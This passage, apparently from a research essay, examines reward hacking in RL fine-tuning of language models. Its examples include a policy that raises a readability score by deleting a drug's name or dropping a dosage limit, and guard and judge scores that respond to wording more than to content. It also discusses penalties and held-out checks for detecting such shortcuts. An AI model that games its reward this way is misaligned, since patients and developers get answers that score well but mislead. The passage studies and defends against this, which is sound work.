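A small weight therefore protects against the shortcut only if the penalty is strong enough relative to that weight. The formula describes the end point of training, and a short run may stop well before it. Many GRPO runs, including those in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025), set the penalty coefficient β to zero, so only the length of the run and the competing rewards limit the shortcut.

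Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. The gold score at a given distance from the starting policy was the same with or without the penalty, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Laidlaw and colleagues got better results from penalties in a similar experiment, which used a large reward model's score as the true reward. The median true reward was 16.37 for the starting policy, 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty. A penalty can therefore prevent displacement, but the results with penalties are for the best weight in each case, and a developer who cannot measure the true reward would have to guess that weight.

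Chi-squared penalises unusual behaviour more heavily than KL does. Suppose a policy learns to end every answer with a phrase that the starting model adds to one answer in ten. If nothing else changes, the KL divergence is log 10, or 2.3, and the square root of χ² is 3. If the starting model adds the phrase to only one answer in a thousand, the KL divergence triples to 6.9, while the square root of χ² grows more than tenfold, to 31.6.

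### Deleting a word or explaining it

Whether features are easier to change than properties depends on the text and on the other rewards. The next table compares two ways of simplifying an instruction that contains a difficult word, using the Flesch-Kincaid grade and the earlier reward mapping.

| Version | Grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Take your diuretic each day. | 5.2 | 0.75 |
| Take your diuretic, a drug that makes you pass more water, each day. | 4.9 | 0.82 |
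| Take your pill each day. | −1.8 | 1.00 |

The explanation improves the score, because its short words more than make up for the longer sentence. But deleting the name is easier and improves the score much more, even though a patient with several kinds of pill then no longer knows which one to take.

The easier change may not remove anything important. In an example from Badrinath and colleagues, the dataset's answer says that people feel sleepy after a meal because digestion takes energy, and calls the feeling "postprandial". The UPO model gave the same explanation in everyday words. A penalty can also discourage a shortcut enough that the policy does something useful instead. For example, a KL penalty led policies rewarded for length to add description.

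Adding a reward component can change the easiest way to raise the reward. A check that the answer names the medicine would remove the advantage of writing "your pill", so the explanation would become the better option. Such checks work well when the shortcut leaves an obvious sign, such as the wrong language in the MO-GRPO experiments.

Length alone does not reveal padding, because a long answer may be long for good reason. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that a length correction changed the trade-off between divergence and quality but did not stop over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. In the same experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

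Earlier experiments support the modest conclusion more consistently than the strong one. The *Keep it Simple* model improved less on Lexile than on the formula used in its reward, and readability training in *RepQA* came at the expense of accuracy in LLaMA but not in Qwen. The four premises show how displacement can happen, but whether it does depends on which way of raising the reward is easiest for a particular policy.

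### Wording, content and the scores in between

The argument depends on a clear difference between word-level measures and content-level properties. Badrinath and colleagues label their reading-level reward "lexical-level" and their safety reward "content-level". But the safety score comes from toxic-bert, which would probably not flag polite instructions for secretly tracking a partner, so "content-level" describes the property they wanted better than the score they used.

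For some prompts, however, toxic-bert measures the right thing. Another prompt in the paper asks for the worst profane words, and the model that had only supervised fine-tuning listed several. If that answer is objectionable, it is because of the words themselves. Of toxic-bert's six labels, obscenity depends mostly on wording, but a threat can be made entirely in ordinary words.

Short sentences full of jargon are another difficult case. A doctor might write, "You have a bleed in the gut. We will scope you and band the varix." This has 15 words and 16 syllables in two sentences, for a Flesch-Kincaid grade of about −0.1 and a full reward. Many patients would not understand it. A list of medical terms might catch "varix", but "scope" and "band" are also everyday words. A better word-level measure would come closer to measuring how easy the text is to understand, but would still fall short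 because the difficulty comes from what the words mean in this sentence.

Word-level measures can fail to detect a missing warning. Suppose an answer about a painkiller says "Take two tablets every four hours if you need them" but leaves out "but no more than eight in a day". Someone who followed it around the clock would take twelve tablets a day. The omission shortens the answer and doesn't change its toxicity score. A program that searches for "no more than" would detect the omission, so a word-level check can work if its designer knows what the answer should contain. But a model trained against this check could pass it by using the phrase about something else.

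A language-model judge can have the opposite problem. It processes the whole answer and is instructed to assess content, but its verdict may depend on a few words, as WildGuard's often did in the refusal-wording audit. WildGuard was among the more accurate guards on ordinary answers, so how much a score depends on content can vary with the text.

These cases suggest that measures differ by degree in how much they respond to changes in wording and in content, rather than falling into two groups. Adding an extra full stop to the blood pressure instruction changed its reward far more than adding the "not" that reversed its meaning. A good rubric judge should show the opposite pattern. The properties themselves do differ in kind, since the number of words in a caption is a fact about wording and whether a patient takes the right dose is not. The risk of displacement is highest when the developer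 wants a content-level property and the score responds mainly to wording, whatever kind of program produces it.

### Detecting displacement

The reward used in training cannot show whether a measure has displaced the property it stands for, because the reward rises whether or not the property improves. One remedy is to also score the outputs with a different kind of scorer that is not used for training, and compare the two scores throughout the run. The over-optimisation studies used gold models for this purpose, and *Jev-as-a-Reward* used separate guard models.

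The held-out scorer must not share the first one's weaknesses. Lexile, for example, also relies on sentence length, along with word frequency, so it can catch only part of what Flesch-Kincaid misses. Gao and colleagues warn that different reward models may be substantially correlated. Laidlaw and colleagues decided against training a language model on their "true" reward because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too. Repeatedly picking checkpoints by a held-out score also optimises for that score, although much more weakly than training on it would.

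A model can also score well on a held-out measure for the wrong reason. In one of the games Çağatan and Zhao used, the hidden measure gave credit for not avoiding a tile that shuts the agent down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect. People therefore need to read a sample of the outputs as well as the scores.

Comprehension tests with readers come closest to measuring the property that a readability reward stands for. Cardon and Doğruöz cite Agrawal and Carpuat (2024), who used such tests to examine whether simplification systems preserve meaning. They also cite a preliminary Italian study that tracked readers' eye movements. Of the readability training experiments described earlier, only *Keep it Simple* tested readers' comprehension.

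Such a test can miss displacement if its questions don't cover the facts that a policy is likely to drop. Someone who has not seen the model's versions should write the questions from the original text and cover its warnings and exceptions. The test also needs enough readers to give about 1,100 independent answers for each version of the text. That number gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 75 per cent correct at the usual significance level. *Keep it Simple* had about 50 submissions per version, with five questions each.

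Paired texts can expose a weakness in a reward before training begins. An editor rewrites an answer several ways without changing its content, then changes one important fact while keeping the wording as close as possible. If the score moves more for the rewrites than for the factual change, the policy will probably be able to raise its score more easily by changing its wording than by improving its content. The refusal-wording audit used such pairs.

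The Blind Spots study applied the method to training, using graders that differed in a few chosen verdicts. A similar test for readability would train one policy on a formula and another on the same formula plus a check for missing facts, then give both policies' answers to readers.
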